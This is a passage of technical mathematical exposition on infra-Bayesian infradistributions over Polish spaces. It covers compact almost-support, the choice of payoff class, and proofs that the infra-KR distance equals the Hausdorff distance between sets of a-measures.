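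This matters because results about the KR distance extend from Lipschitz functions to other payoffs by uniform approximation, which works on a compact space. But no Lipschitz function stays within 0.9 of sin(x²) on the whole line, since it would have to climb from below −0.1 to above 0.1 over arbitrarily short distances. (The whole numbers with their usual metric don't have this problem, because every bounded function on them is Lipschitz.)

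### Supports and almost-supports

For any probability distribution on the real line and any ε > 0, some bounded interval contains all but ε of the probability. Appel and Kosoy impose an analogous condition on infradistributions, stated in terms of the values of payoff functions.

A closed set B is a support of h if h(f) = h(f′) whenever f and f′ agree on B. It is an ε-almost-support if

|h(f) − h(f′)| ≤ ε‖f − f′‖ whenever f and f′ agree on B,

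where ‖f − f′‖ is the largest difference between the two payoffs. For a single probability distribution, this says that the weight outside B is at most ε. The functional h has compact almost-support if it has a compact ε-almost-support for every ε > 0.

Compact almost-supports make up for the loss of uniform approximation, because an approximation now has to be good only on a compact set. Suppose h has Lipschitz constant L, C is an ε-almost-support, and f and f′ differ by at most δ on C. Then

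|h(f) − h(f′)| ≤ Lδ + ε‖f − f′‖.

The proof uses the function g = f + max(−δ, min(δ, f′ − f)), which moves the value of f at each point towards that of f′ by at most δ. Since g is within δ of f everywhere, h(f) and h(g) differ by at most Lδ. On C, g equals f′, and elsewhere it is no further from f′ than f is, so h(g) and h(f′) differ by at most ε‖f − f′‖. Appel obtains such a g from Michael's selection theorem, but the explicit formula is enough.

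For example, let h take the worst case over all distributions on the real line for which the mean of x² is at most 1. By Chebyshev's inequality, each has at most 0.01 of its weight outside [−10, 10], so this interval is a 0.01-almost-support. Let g equal sin(x²) on the interval and the constant sin(100) outside it. Then g has Lipschitz constant at most 20 and differs from sin(x²) by at most 2. The values of the payoffs g and sin(x²) under h therefore differ by at most 0.02, and a longer interval gives a better approximation.

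*LBIT Proofs 6* uses an approximation of this kind to show that two infradistributions are identical if they agree on all uniformly continuous payoffs. For any bounded continuous f, there are uniformly continuous functions fₙ that converge to f uniformly on every compact set. If infradistributions h and h′ agree on every fₙ, they also agree on f, since h(fₙ) tends to h(f) and h′(fₙ) to h′(f).

Appel and Kosoy also proved that every infradistribution has a smallest support, which is the intersection of all its supports. Their proof depends on compact almost-support because nested compact sets come arbitrarily close to their intersection, whereas nested closed sets such as [n, ∞) can have an empty intersection.

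### Relative compactness of the measure parts

An infradistribution must have relatively compact measure parts in set form or, equivalently, a finite Lipschitz constant and compact almost-support in functional form. To show the equivalence, let H be a closed, convex, upper-complete and normalised set of a-measures with expectation functional h.

Suppose the measure parts of H are relatively compact. By Prokhorov's criterion, their masses have a common bound L, and for every ε there is a compact set C outside which each measure has mass at most ε. For every (m, b) in H, the values m(f) + b and m(f′) + b then differ by at most L‖f − f′‖, and by at most ε‖f − f′‖ if f and f′ agree on C. The infima over H satisfy the same bounds, so h has Lipschitz constant at most L and C is an ε-almost-support.

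Conversely, suppose that h has Lipschitz constant L and a compact ε-almost-support C. Take any (m, b) in H and any continuous function g with values in [0, 1] that is 0 on C. For every t > 0, the payoff −tg agrees with the constant payoff 0 on C, so h(−tg) ≥ −εt. Since (m, b) belongs to H, we also have −t m(g) + b ≥ h(−tg). Combining the two inequalities gives

m(g) ≤ ε + b/t.

Because t can be arbitrarily large, m(g) ≤ ε. Each function min(1, k · d(x, C)) qualifies as g, where d(x, C) is the distance from x to C. As k grows, these functions increase to the function that is 1 outside C and 0 on C, so m has weight at most ε outside C. The same argument with the constant payoff −t and L in place of ε gives m(1) ≤ L. If h has compact almost-support, such a set C exists for every ε, and the measure parts are relatively compact by Prokhorov's criterion.

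This result replaces the compactness lemma. For any bound B, the points of H with b ≤ B form a compact set, because they are a closed subset of the product of a compact set of measures and the interval [0, B]. For any payoff f, points with a very large b term give f a value far above h(f), so it is enough to minimize over one of these compact sets, and some point of H therefore attains the worst case for f.

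### Two hypotheses about a whole number

Complete ignorance about a whole number corresponds to h(f) = inf f(n). The first section ruled out this limit because its measures include every point mass, and it also fails the compact almost-support condition. The compact sets of whole numbers are the finite ones. For any finite set C, let f be 0 everywhere, and let f′ be 0 on C and −1 elsewhere. The two payoffs agree on C and differ by at most 1, but h(f) = 0 and h(f′) = −1. So C is not an ε-almost-support for any ε below 1.

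Complete ignorance about a whole number is arguably a reasonable state of mind. A partial remedy is to add a point "infinity" to the whole numbers, which makes the space compact and complete ignorance admissible. But continuous payoffs must then converge as the number grows, which rules out a bet that the number is even. Hypotheses about infinite sequences of bits need no such remedy because those sequences already form a compact space, so "every other bit is a 0" is a legitimate infradistribution.

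The hypothesis that the number has a mean of at most 10 passes the test. By Markov's inequality, a distribution on the whole numbers with mean at most 10 puts at most 10/1001 of its probability on numbers above 1000. So {0, …, 1000} is a 0.01-almost-support, and {0, …, N} is an ε-almost-support for any N ≥ 10/ε. The smallest support is still the whole space, because every number has positive probability under some distribution in the set. An infradistribution can therefore have compact almost-support without having compact support.

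If this hypothesis instead requires a mean of exactly 10, all its values stay the same. Moving a tiny amount of weight to an enormous number can raise a lower mean to 10, but hardly changes the expected value of a bounded payoff. For the same reason, requiring a mean of at least 10 gives complete ignorance, and so does not define an infradistribution.

### From payoffs in [0, 1] to all bounded payoffs

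The proof that m(g) ≤ ε uses payoffs −tg with arbitrarily large t. The August theory allowed only payoffs between 0 and 1, and a similar argument with the payoff 1 − g gives only m(g) ≤ ε + (λ + b − 1), where λ is the mass of m. This bound is weak for points where λ + b is well above 1. So when Appel and Kosoy moved to Polish spaces, they also allowed all bounded continuous payoffs.

The larger class of payoffs makes the upper completion much smaller. For payoffs in [0, 1], adding an sa-measure to a point never lowers its value, so the August sets contained all such sums. Over the whole numbers, the set for even the simple hypothesis "the outcome is certainly 0" would then contain the point mass at 0 plus c times the point mass at n, with b = 0, for every c ≥ 0 and every n. The measure parts of this set have unbounded mass and are not tight.

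Suppose instead that adding (m, b) must not lower the value of any bounded continuous payoff, so that m(f) + b ≥ 0 for every such f. Replacing f by tf and dividing by t gives m(f) + b/t ≥ 0 for every t > 0, hence m(f) ≥ 0. The same holds for −f, so m(f) = 0 for every f and m is the zero measure. Adding (m, b) can therefore only raise the b term, leaving the measure parts unchanged.

H also no longer contains signed measures. If m(g) were negative for some g ≥ 0, then m(tg) + b would fall below 0 for large t, while h(tg) ≥ 0 because h is monotone, so (m, b) could not belong to H. Since all the measures are non-negative, the earlier problems with the KR distance do not arise. Minimal points also become easy to find. The August theory needed Zorn's lemma to show that they exist. Now the minimal point below (m, b) has the same measure m, and its b term is the supremum of h(f) − m(f) over all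 payoffs f.

Appel made the change mainly because it improves the operations that combine infradistributions. One of these operations intersects two sets H and H′ to combine the information in both. Another takes a separate hypothesis about each of two quantities and forms the least informative joint hypothesis about them. The change also allows the space of infradistributions over a Polish space to be Polish itself.

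### The costs of the larger class

An agent whose payoffs always lie in [0, 1] has no use for the values of other payoffs, yet two infradistributions may differ only in those values. This can happen even when there is only one possible outcome, so that a payoff is just a number c. Let

h₁(c) = c and h₂(c) = min(2c, 1).

The first comes from a measure of mass 1 with b = 0. The second comes from a measure of mass 2 with b = 0 together with the zero measure with b = 1. Their minimum, which represents not knowing which of the two applies, equals c for every payoff c in [0, 1], so it agrees with h₁ there. At c = −1, however, h₁ is −1 and the minimum is −2.

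The normalisation h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1 also becomes somewhat arbitrary. If payoffs lie in [0, 1], it fixes the values of the worst payoff, 0, and the best, 1. Among all bounded payoffs there is no worst or best, and we could equally require h(−1) = −1, which h₂ violates. Appel mentions the further drawback that isotonic infradistributions, a class closely tied to proper scoring rules (rules that reward forecasters for honest probabilities), behave well only when payoffs are restricted to [0, 1].

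The new definition also excludes some functionals that cause no problems when payoffs stay within a fixed bound. One example is h(f) = min (f(n) + n), where the minimum is over all whole numbers n. If the payoffs lie between −5 and 5, no outcome above 10 can affect the minimum. But the set of measure parts is not relatively compact, because it includes the point mass at every whole number. Appel later weakened compact almost-support by letting the compact set depend on a bound on the size of the payoffs, and this functional satisfies the weaker condition.

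Because of these drawbacks, Appel spent about a month trying to make the [0, 1] version work before giving up. Nearly all his proofs about distances between infradistributions use compactness arguments that require the smaller upper completion. He also considered embedding the old infradistributions in the new class by giving each one its largest extension to all bounded payoffs. This embedding does not preserve minima. In the one-outcome example, h₁ and h₂ are both the largest extensions of their restrictions to [0, 1], but their minimum is not, because h₁ has the same restriction as the minimum and is larger at −1.

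Another option was to treat infradistributions that agree on all payoffs in [0, 1] as a single object. Appel expected the resulting space to be at least a Suslin space, meaning a continuous image of a Polish space, but did not know whether it would behave well. He later proved, using a revised metric and a slightly different class of functionals, that the [0, 1] version gives a compact Polish space when X is compact. For general Polish X, he proved that the space is Polish if every minimal point satisfies λ + b = 1, but left open whether it is Polish without that condition.

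### Why payoffs must be continuous

Ordinary probability theory assigns expected values to all bounded measurable functions, including discontinuous ones such as the function that is 1 on positive numbers and 0 elsewhere. Allowing such functions as payoffs would let an agent update on any measurable event. With continuous payoffs, an agent can update directly on an event only if its indicator function is continuous, and on the real line only the empty set and the whole line qualify. The agent can still update using a continuous likelihood function that rises gradually from 0 to 1.

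Appel considered measurable payoffs but decided against them, because the correspondence between functionals and sets would then require finitely additive measures. The weights that such a measure gives to disjoint sets add up for finitely many sets, but not necessarily for infinitely many. For example, a nonprincipal ultrafilter on the whole numbers defines a finitely additive measure that gives every set weight 0 or 1 and every finite set weight 0. Each single number then has weight 0, but the set of all whole numbers has weight 1. Mejía and Uribe-Zapata (2025), in *Finitely additive measures on Boolean algebras*, classify the measures that give every finite set weight 0, which they call free, and develop a theory of integration for finitely additive measures. Appel thought that an infradistribution theory based on finitely additive measures was probably possible, but every proof would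 need rechecking, since most of the standard results he relied on assume countable additivity.

Finitely additive measures can also cause problems when all payoffs are continuous. Every function on the whole numbers is continuous, and the functional h(f) = lim inf f(n) on bounded payoffs is monotone, concave, normalised and Lipschitz, but it does not come from any set of a-measures. If (m, b) belonged to such a set, the payoff that is t from N onwards and 0 before would give t · m({N, N + 1, …}) + b ≥ t for every t > 0. Letting t grow gives m({N, N + 1, …}) ≥ 1 for every N, which is impossible for a finite, countably additive measure. The functional also has no smallest support, since every set {N, N + 1, …} is a support and these sets have an empty intersection.

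The example exposed a gap in Appel's December proof of the correspondence. The proof assumed that every continuous linear functional on the bounded continuous functions is a countably additive measure. Appel later repaired it by using a different topology on the payoff functions. The definition of an infradistribution already excludes the lim inf functional, which lacks compact almost-support because its value depends only on payoffs outside any given finite set.

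If payoffs only had to be measurable, compact almost-support would no longer guarantee that a set of countably additive a-measures represents the functional. On [0, 1], for example, the functional lim inf f(1/n) has compact almost-support because the space is compact. For continuous f it equals f(0), so the point mass at 0 represents it. For measurable f, the argument just given for the whole numbers applies to the points 1/N, 1/(N + 1), … and shows that no set of countably additive a-measures represents it.

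## Distance between infradistributions

An infradistribution can be described as a set H of a-measures or as an expectation functional h, and each description gives a distance. The Hausdorff distance measures how far the points of one set can lie from the other set. The infra-KR distance measures how much two functionals can differ in the value they assign to a payoff function, relative to the function's size and steepness. Appel and Kosoy proved in December 2020 that the two distances are within a factor of 2 of each other, and a small refinement of their argument shows that the distances are equal.

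### The Hausdorff distance between sets

Let T be the set of test functions that define the KR distance, which are the 1-Lipschitz functions with values in [−1, 1]. The distance between two a-measures, d(m, m′) + |b − b′|, equals the largest difference between m(f) + b and m′(f) + b′ over all f in T. This is because T contains −f whenever it contains f. For at least one of f and −f, the difference between the integrals has the same direction as b − b′, so the two differences add up.

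The distance from an a-measure to a set H′ is its distance to the nearest point of H′. A nearest point exists because the points of H′ with b terms below any given bound form a compact set. The Hausdorff distance between H and H′ is the smallest r such that every point of H lies within r of H′ and every point of H′ lies within r of H.

For example, take two outcomes, 0 and 1, at distance 1 from each other, and compare two hypotheses about the probability p of outcome 1. Under the first, p lies in [0.2, 0.5], and under the second, p lies in [0.3, 0.9]. The KR distance between two distributions on these outcomes is the difference between their values of p. The distribution in the first hypothesis furthest from the second has p = 0.2, at distance 0.1. The distribution in the second furthest from the first has p = 0.9, at distance 0.4. The Hausdorff distance is the larger of the two, 0.4. For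 any two intervals [a, b] and [a′, b′], the same calculation gives the larger of |a − a′| and |b − b′|, which is the metric on intervals from the first section.

The definition has to include distances in both directions, from each set to the other. Every distribution with p in [0.3, 0.5] also has p in [0.3, 0.9], so every point of the smaller set is at distance 0 from the larger one. The hypotheses still differ, since the larger set contains a distribution at distance 0.4 from the smaller one.

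The sets H and H′ are unbounded in b, but their Hausdorff distance is always finite. For any point (m, b) of H, normalisation gives a point (m′, 0) of H′, and by upper completeness (m′, b) is also in H′. The distance between (m, b) and (m′, b) is at most the sum of the masses of m and m′, and these masses have a common bound.

Upper completeness can also shorten distances. The non-crisp infradistribution of the first section had two extreme minimal points, the fair distribution with b = 0 and the a-measure with weights 0.1 and 0.7 and b = 0.2. These points are 0.6 apart, and the b terms account for 0.2 of that. The set for the ordinary fair coin contains the fair distribution with every b ≥ 0, including b = 0.2, so the second point is only 0.4 away from that set. The other points of the infradistribution are no further away, and the Hausdorff distance between the infradistribution and the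 fair coin's set is 0.4.

The Hausdorff construction also works with other distances between measures. Caprio, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces*, apply it to credal sets over a compact space. They choose a sequence of functions u₁, u₂, … that is dense among the continuous functions with values in [−1, 1], and measure the distance between distributions P and Q by the sum of |P(uⱼ) − Q(uⱼ)| / 2ʲ⁺¹ over all j. This distance also gives the weak topology, but its values depend on the order of the sequence and have no direct meaning for payoffs. The KR distance leads to a simple formula for functionals because its values do have such a meaning.

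### The infra-KR distance between functionals

The infra-KR distance between two infradistributions h and h′ is

the supremum of |h(f) − h′(f)| / max(1, Li(f), ‖f‖) over all bounded Lipschitz functions f,

where Li(f) is the Lipschitz constant of f and ‖f‖ is its sup norm. It is always finite, because h(0) = h′(0) = 0 and both functionals are Lipschitz, so |h(f) − h′(f)| is at most a constant times ‖f‖.

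For ordinary probability distributions μ and μ′, the formula gives back the KR distance. Let M be the denominator for a function f. The function f/M is then 1-Lipschitz with values in [−1, 1], so it belongs to T. Expected values are linear, so

|μ(f) − μ′(f)| / M = |μ(f/M) − μ′(f/M)|,

and every ratio in the formula is a difference that the KR distance already takes into account. Conversely, a function in T has denominator exactly 1. The argument needs only that dividing a payoff by a positive number divides its value by the same number. This also holds for crisp infradistributions, so for them, too, it is enough to compare values on T.

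In the interval example, let s = f(1) − f(0), so |s| is the Lipschitz constant of f. If s is positive, the worst case is the lowest p in each interval, and the values f(0) + 0.2s and f(0) + 0.3s differ by 0.1s. If s is negative, the worst case is the highest p, and the values f(0) + 0.5s and f(0) + 0.9s differ by 0.4|s|. The difference divided by |s| is therefore at most 0.4. The payoff that is 1 on outcome 0 and 0 on outcome 1 attains this bound, with a value of 0.5 under the first hypothesis and 0.1 under the second. The infra-KR distance is therefore 0.4, the same as the Hausdorff distance.

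For infradistributions that are not crisp, comparing values on T is not enough. Suppose there is only one possible outcome, so a payoff is a number c, and compare h(c) = c with h′(c) = min(c, 10). h′ is an infradistribution with two extreme minimal points, one with mass 1 and b = 0 and the other with mass 0 and b = 10. The two functions agree on every payoff up to 10, so a comparison on T alone would give distance 0. The infra-KR distance also includes larger payoffs. At c = 1000 the values are 1000 and 10, which gives a ratio of 0.99, and the supremum of this ratio over all payoffs is 1.

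The same happens in the comparison with the fair coin. A payoff of t on outcome 0 and nothing on outcome 1 has value 0.5t for the fair coin and, when t ≥ 1, value 0.1t + 0.2 for the non-crisp infradistribution. The ratio is 0.4 − 0.2/t, which equals 0.2 for t = 1 and 0.398 for t = 100. The supremum is 0.4, again the Hausdorff distance, but no payoff attains it.

### The three terms of the denominator

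Each term in max(1, Li(f), ‖f‖) prevents a different kind of payoff function from dominating the comparison.

The Lipschitz constant limits the influence of steep functions. Without it, a payoff could change from 1 to −1 between two neighbouring outcomes, and hypotheses that differ by a tiny shift would be far apart. Total variation has this problem, as discussed below.

The sup norm limits the influence of large payoffs. A constant payoff has Lipschitz constant 0 however large it is. With a single outcome, the infradistributions h(c) = c and h′(c) = min(c, 2c) differ by t at the payoff c = −t for every t > 0, so without the sup norm their distance would be infinite. Among ordinary distributions on the real line, the point masses at 0 and 1000 would also be at distance 1000 instead of 2, and a distribution without a finite mean would be infinitely far from every point mass.

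The number 1 limits the influence of small payoffs. For crisp infradistributions it makes no difference, because their ratios do not depend on the scale of f. For others, it prevents the distance from depending on the slope of h near the payoff 0. Take a single outcome again and compare

h(c) = min(2c, c) and h′(c) = min(2c, 0.99c + 0.01).

Both h and h′ have a minimal point with mass 2 and b = 0. The other extreme minimal point has mass 1 and b = 0 for h, and mass 0.99 and b = 0.01 for h′, so the two infradistributions should count as close. But a payoff of 0.005 has value 0.005 under h and 0.01 under h′. If we divided the difference by the size of the payoff, the ratio would be 1, and replacing 0.99 and 0.01 with 0.9999 and 0.0001 would still give a ratio of 1 for a smaller payoff. With the 1 in the denominator, the distance between h and h′ is 0.01.

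The infra-KR distance depends on the metric of the outcome space because its denominator involves slopes. The Hausdorff distance based on KR also depends on that metric.

### The total-variation analogue

The most obvious distance between two functionals h and h′ uses only the sup norm, and is the supremum of |h(f) − h′(f)| / ‖f‖ over all nonzero bounded continuous functions f. For ordinary distributions it equals the total variation distance, and Appel and Kosoy regard it as the total variation distance for infradistributions. In the interval example the distance is 0.8, attained by the payoff that is 1 on outcome 0 and −1 on outcome 1. This is twice the infra-KR distance, because the payoff may now differ by 2 between the outcomes.

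On larger spaces, infradistributions can converge in the infra-KR distance but not in the total variation distance. Let the outcomes be the numbers in [0, 1], and compare the hypotheses "the outcome is at most 0.5" and "the outcome is at most 0.5 + ε", with nothing else known in either case. A 1-Lipschitz payoff can fall by at most ε between 0.5 and 0.5 + ε, so its minimum over the longer interval is at most ε below its minimum over the shorter one. The payoff f(x) = −x attains this difference, so the infra-KR distance is ε. But a continuous payoff can equal 1 up to 0.5 and fall to −1 at 0.5 + ε. The total variation distance is therefore 2 for every ε > 0, and the second hypothesis does not converge to the first in total variation as ε shrinks.

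For credal sets, the total-variation analogue can also be described in terms of sets. *Generalized Divergence Measures and Weak Convergence for the Sets of Probability Measures* (Li and Yu, 2025) studies weakly compact convex sets of probability distributions on a Polish space. It shows that the Hausdorff distance based on total variation is half the largest difference between the two sets' upper expectations over continuous functions with values in [−1, 1]. The half comes from the paper's convention for total variation. Upper and lower expectations give the same supremum because the upper expectation of f is minus the lower expectation of −f. The paper also proves that if the outcome space has finite diameter, convergence in this distance implies convergence in the Hausdorff distance based on Wasserstein distance. The example with 0.5 + ε shows that the converse fails.

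For infradistributions that are not crisp, the total-variation analogue no longer matches a Hausdorff distance, because it divides by ‖f‖ even when ‖f‖ is less than 1. For example, suppose there is only one outcome, with payoff c. The functionals min(2c, c) and min(2c, 0.99c + 0.01) are then at distance 1 under the analogue, although their sets are at Hausdorff distance 0.01. Steep payoffs can't cause this discrepancy, since every payoff function on a single outcome is constant. Dividing by max(1, ‖f‖) instead would remove it.

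A third option is to compare only the lower probabilities of events. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (Chau, Caprio and Muandet, 2025) does this with the Choquet integral, which computes a value for f from the lower probabilities of the events "f is at least t" for all thresholds t. Its lower Dudley metric takes the largest difference between two such integrals over functions whose sup norm and Lipschitz constant sum to at most 1. The formula resembles infra-KR, but the Choquet integral can be lower than the worst-case expectation. The two agree for every function only when the lower probability is 2-monotone.

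The difference matters because two credal sets can have the same lower probabilities but different worst-case expectations, and an agent that maximises worst-case expectations needs a distance that separates them. On three outcomes, suppose the first set consists of all mixtures of the distributions (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). The second consists of every distribution that gives the first outcome a probability between 0.2 and 0.4 and the second outcome a probability between 0.3 and 0.4. Every event has the same lower probability under both sets, so their distance is 0 under every metric based on Choquet integrals. But a payoff of −1 on the first outcome, 1 on the second and 0 on the third has worst-case expectation 0 under the first set and −0.1 under the second. If the outcomes are at distance 1 from one another, this payoff has Lipschitz constant 2, so the infra-KR distance is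 at least 0.05.

### Proof that infra-KR is a metric

Symmetry is immediate from the formula. For the triangle inequality, take three infradistributions h, h′ and h″. For each f,

|h(f) − h″(f)| ≤ |h(f) − h′(f)| + |h′(f) − h″(f)|.

Dividing by the denominator for f and taking suprema gives the inequality for the distances. It is harder to show that two infradistributions at distance 0 are identical, because the distance compares h and h′ only on Lipschitz functions, whereas both assign values to all bounded continuous functions.

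Suppose the distance is 0, so that h and h′ agree on every bounded Lipschitz function. Let f be any bounded continuous function, and for k = 1, 2, 3, … define

fₖ(x) = the infimum of f(y) + k · d(x, y) over all outcomes y.

Each fₖ is Lipschitz with constant at most k. Its values lie between −‖f‖ and ‖f‖, and as k grows, fₖ(x) increases to f(x) at every point x. Since f and every fₖ are continuous, Dini's theorem implies that this convergence is uniform on every compact set. As the previous section showed, compact almost-support then implies that h(fₖ) converges to h(f) and h′(fₖ) to h′(f). Since h(fₖ) = h′(fₖ) for every k, h and h′ agree on f.

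The conclusion would be false without compact almost-support. Let xₙ be the nth peak of sin(x²) on the positive half-line and yₙ the trough that follows it, and define

h(f) = lim inf f(xₙ) and h′(f) = lim inf f(yₙ).

Both functionals are monotone, concave, normalised and Lipschitz. The gap between xₙ and yₙ shrinks to zero, so a Lipschitz function has nearly the same value at both points when n is large, and h and h′ agree on all bounded Lipschitz functions. But they differ on f(x) = sin(x²), where h(f) = 1 and h′(f) = −1, so the formula would give distance 0 between two different functionals. Like the lim inf functional in the previous section, h and h′ lack compact almost-support, so they are not infradistributions.

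### The two distances bound each other

Appel and Kosoy's theorem states that for any two infradistributions,

Hausdorff distance ≤ infra-KR distance ≤ 2 × Hausdorff distance.

Metrics that satisfy such a pair of inequalities are strongly equivalent. They have the same convergent sequences and the same Cauchy sequences, and a bound on one gives a bound on the other up to a constant factor.

For the upper bound on infra-KR, let r be the Hausdorff distance between H and H′. Take any bounded Lipschitz function f and let M = max(1, Li(f), ‖f‖). Some point (m, b) of H attains the worst case for f, and some point (m′, b′) of H′ lies within r of it. Write ψ and ψ′ for the functions that these two a-measures define, so that ψ(f) = m(f) + b = h(f) and ψ′(f) = m′(f) + b′ ≥ h′(f). On test functions in T, ψ and ψ′ differ by at most r. The function f may lie outside T, but f/M and the constant 0 both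 belong to T. Since ψ is linear apart from its constant term,

ψ(f) = M ψ(f/M) − (M − 1) ψ(0),

and the same formula holds for ψ′. Replacing ψ with ψ′ changes the first term on the right by at most Mr and the second by at most (M − 1)r. It follows that

h′(f) ≤ ψ′(f) ≤ h(f) + (2M − 1)r.

Swapping h and h′ gives the same bound in the other direction. Dividing by M shows that the infra-KR distance is less than 2r, or equal to 0 if r = 0.

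This calculation allows the errors at f/M and at 0 to take their worst values at the same time, which cannot happen. By the bound from the section on measures, the two a-measures' values at f differ by at most M times the distance between the a-measures, because rescaling changes the integrals but not the b terms. The total error at f is therefore at most Mr, so the infra-KR distance is at most r. This upper bound and the lower bound proved next show that the two distances are equal.

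The factor of 2 does matter if the distance between a-measures is the larger of d(m, m′) and |b − b′| instead of their sum. With a single outcome, compare h(c) = min(2c, 1) with h′(c) = min(c, 2c, 1). The infra-KR distance is 1/2, attained at the payoff c = 1/2, where h = 1 and h′ = 1/2. The set H′ contains the point with mass 1 and b = 0. In the sum distance, the nearest point of H has mass 1 and b = 1/2, also at distance 1/2. With the larger difference instead, the point with mass 4/3 and b = 1/3 is closer, at distance 1/3. The theorem's inequalities are then 1/3 ≤ 1/2 ≤ 2/3.

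### The lower bound by separation

It remains to show that the Hausdorff distance is at most the infra-KR distance, which we now call r. Let (m, b) be any point of H, and let ψ(f) = m(f) + b, so that ψ ≥ h. We need a point (m′, b′) of H′ within r of (m, b), or in terms of functions, an affine function ψ′ (a linear function plus a constant) that satisfies ψ′ ≥ h′ everywhere and differs from ψ by at most r on T.

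Each functional has a graph over the space of all bounded continuous functions. The graph of ψ′ must be a hyperplane that lies above the graph of h′ and, over T, lies between ψ − r and ψ + r. The Hahn–Banach theorem gives a hyperplane separating two disjoint convex sets if one of them is open, so Appel chooses two sets of pairs (f, y), where f is a payoff function and y is a number, to describe the regions the hyperplane must avoid on either side.

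- The set A contains everything that must lie below the hyperplane. It consists of all mixtures p(f′, y′) + (1 − p)(f*, y*) with 0 ≤ p < 1, where f′ is in T and y′ < ψ(f′) − r, while f* is any bounded continuous function and y* < h′(f*).
- The set B contains what must lie on or above the hyperplane. It consists of all pairs (f, y) with f in T and y ≥ ψ(f) + r.

Both sets are convex. A is convex because h′ is concave, so the region below its graph is convex, and mixing two convex regions gives a convex set. A is also open, because the region strictly below the graph of the Lipschitz function h′ is open and every point of A is a mixture in which this region has positive weight 1 − p.

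To show that the sets are disjoint, suppose that some pair (f, y) belongs to both. Then f = pf′ + (1 − p)f*. Membership in B gives y ≥ ψ(f) + r, and membership in A gives

y < p(ψ(f′) − r) + (1 − p)h′(f*).

Because ψ is affine, ψ(f) = pψ(f′) + (1 − p)ψ(f*). Substituting this, the terms pψ(f′) cancel, which leaves

(1 + p)r < (1 − p)(h′(f*) − ψ(f*)) ≤ (1 − p)(h′(f*) − h(f*)).

The last step uses ψ ≥ h. So h and h′ would have to differ by more than r(1 + p)/(1 − p) at f*. This is possible only if f* is steep or large, and the mixture limits how steep or large it can be. Solving for f* gives

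f* = (f − pf′) / (1 − p).

Both f and f′ belong to T, so their Lipschitz constants and sup norms are at most 1. Hence the Lipschitz constant and the sup norm of f* are at most (1 + p)/(1 − p), a number that is itself at least 1. By the definition of the infra-KR distance,

h′(f*) − h(f*) ≤ r(1 + p)/(1 − p).

Multiplying by 1 − p gives (1 − p)(h′(f*) − h(f*)) ≤ (1 + p)r, which contradicts the strict inequality above. A and B are therefore disjoint.

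The Hahn–Banach theorem now gives a hyperplane with A strictly below it and B on or above it. Since A contains points over every bounded continuous function, including those in T, the hyperplane cannot be vertical, so it is the graph of a continuous affine function ψ′. Since A contains the region below the graph of h′, we have ψ′ ≥ h′. Points of A with p close to 1 come arbitrarily close to the graph of ψ − r over T, so ψ′ ≥ ψ − r on T. Since B lies on or above the graph of ψ′, we also have ψ′ ≤ ψ + r on T.

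It remains to show that the linear part of ψ′ comes from a countably additive measure, since a continuous linear functional on the bounded continuous functions need not. The inequality ψ′ ≥ h′ implies that this part is non-negative on non-negative functions. It also implies, by the argument the previous section used for measures, that this part is at most ε on any function with values in [0, 1] that vanishes on a compact ε-almost-support of h′. A functional with these two properties is integration against a finite measure m′. The constant b′ = ψ′(0) is at least h′(0) = 0, so (m′, b′) is an a-measure. It belongs to H′ because ψ′ ≥ h′, and it is within r of (m, b). The same construction with h and h′ exchanged covers the points of H′, which completes the proof.

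### A shorter proof by minimax

For crisp infradistributions, the equality of the two distances predates infra-Bayesianism. *Generalized Wasserstein distance and weak convergence of sublinear expectations* (Li and Lin, 2015) proves it for weakly compact convex sets of probability distributions that satisfy a condition on their tails. The paper uses the Wasserstein distance, so its test functions are 1-Lipschitz but need not have values in [−1, 1].

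The proof starts from the distance between a distribution μ in the first set and the second set, which is the minimum over distributions ν in the second set of the maximum over test functions f of μ(f) − ν(f). This expression is linear in both ν and f, and the second set is compact, so Sion's minimax theorem allows the minimum and maximum to be swapped. For a fixed f, the minimum over ν is μ(f) minus the upper expectation of f under the second set. Taking the supremum over μ gives the upper expectation of f under the first set minus that under the second. Repeating the argument with the sets exchanged and taking the larger result shows that the Hausdorff distance equals the largest difference between the two upper expectations over all f.

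A version of this argument also works for general infradistributions when X is compact, and it explains where the denominator of infra-KR comes from. The distance from (m, b) to (m′, b′) is the maximum of

m′(f) − m(f) + s(b′ − b)

over all f in T and all numbers s in [−1, 1]. On a compact space T is compact, so the minimum over H′ and the maximum over f and s can change places. If s is negative, the minimum over H′ is −∞, because b′ can be arbitrarily large. If s is positive, write g = f/s. The minimum is then s(h′(g) − m(g) − b), and the supremum over all (m, b) in H turns it into s(h′(g) − h(g)). (The case s = 0 is a limit of positive values of s.)

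The function g can be any Lipschitz function, provided that sg belongs to T and s is at most 1. The largest such s is 1/max(1, Li(g), ‖g‖). The Lipschitz constant Li(g) and the sup norm ‖g‖ come from the distance between measures, and the 1 comes from the distance between b terms.

### Functionals and sets in practice

With the functional description, a bound on the distance between infradistributions gives a bound on how much an agent can lose by using an approximation. Suppose a payoff function has values in [0, 1] and Lipschitz constant 5, and the agent's approximate hypothesis is within infra-KR distance 0.01 of the intended infradistribution for every policy. Then the agent's estimate of each policy's value is off by at most 0.05. The policy it chooses may be overrated by 0.05 and the best policy underrated by 0.05, so the agent loses at most 0.1.

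Functionals also make it easy to prove that two infradistributions are far apart, since one payoff function is enough, and to track how distances change under operations. If we average infradistributions hᵢ with fixed weights and replace each hᵢ with h′ᵢ, the average moves by at most the weighted average of the individual distances. Under the same replacement, the minimum of the hᵢ, which represents not knowing which of them applies, moves by at most the largest of those distances. Both bounds follow in one line from the formula for infra-KR, without working out the new set of a-measures.

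Appel nevertheless finds the set description much more useful for proofs. Closedness, convexity and upper completeness are conditions on individual points and their limits, so we can follow a sequence of points through a sequence of sets. Compactness arguments also need sets, because Prokhorov's criterion applies to collections of measures.

The set description is also convenient for computation. The implementation in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) stores an infradistribution as a finite list of extremal minimal points, which are the minimal points that are not mixtures of others. Two such lists are enough to compute the Hausdorff distance between their infradistributions. The distance from a point to a convex set is a convex function of the point, so its largest value over all mixtures of the listed points occurs at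 a listed point. Raising the b term never increases the distance, because the nearest point of the other set can rise by the same amount. On a finite outcome space, the computation therefore needs only one linear programme for each point on the two lists.

The functional description of a crisp infradistribution can also reduce to a countable list of numbers. Caprio and colleagues show that the expectations of a countable dense family of continuous functions determine a credal set over a compact space. They also characterise which sequences can arise and give a formula that recovers the set from its sequence. They trace the idea of representing convex sets by functionals to work by Rådström and Hörmander in the 1950s.

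## Completeness and independence from the chosen metric

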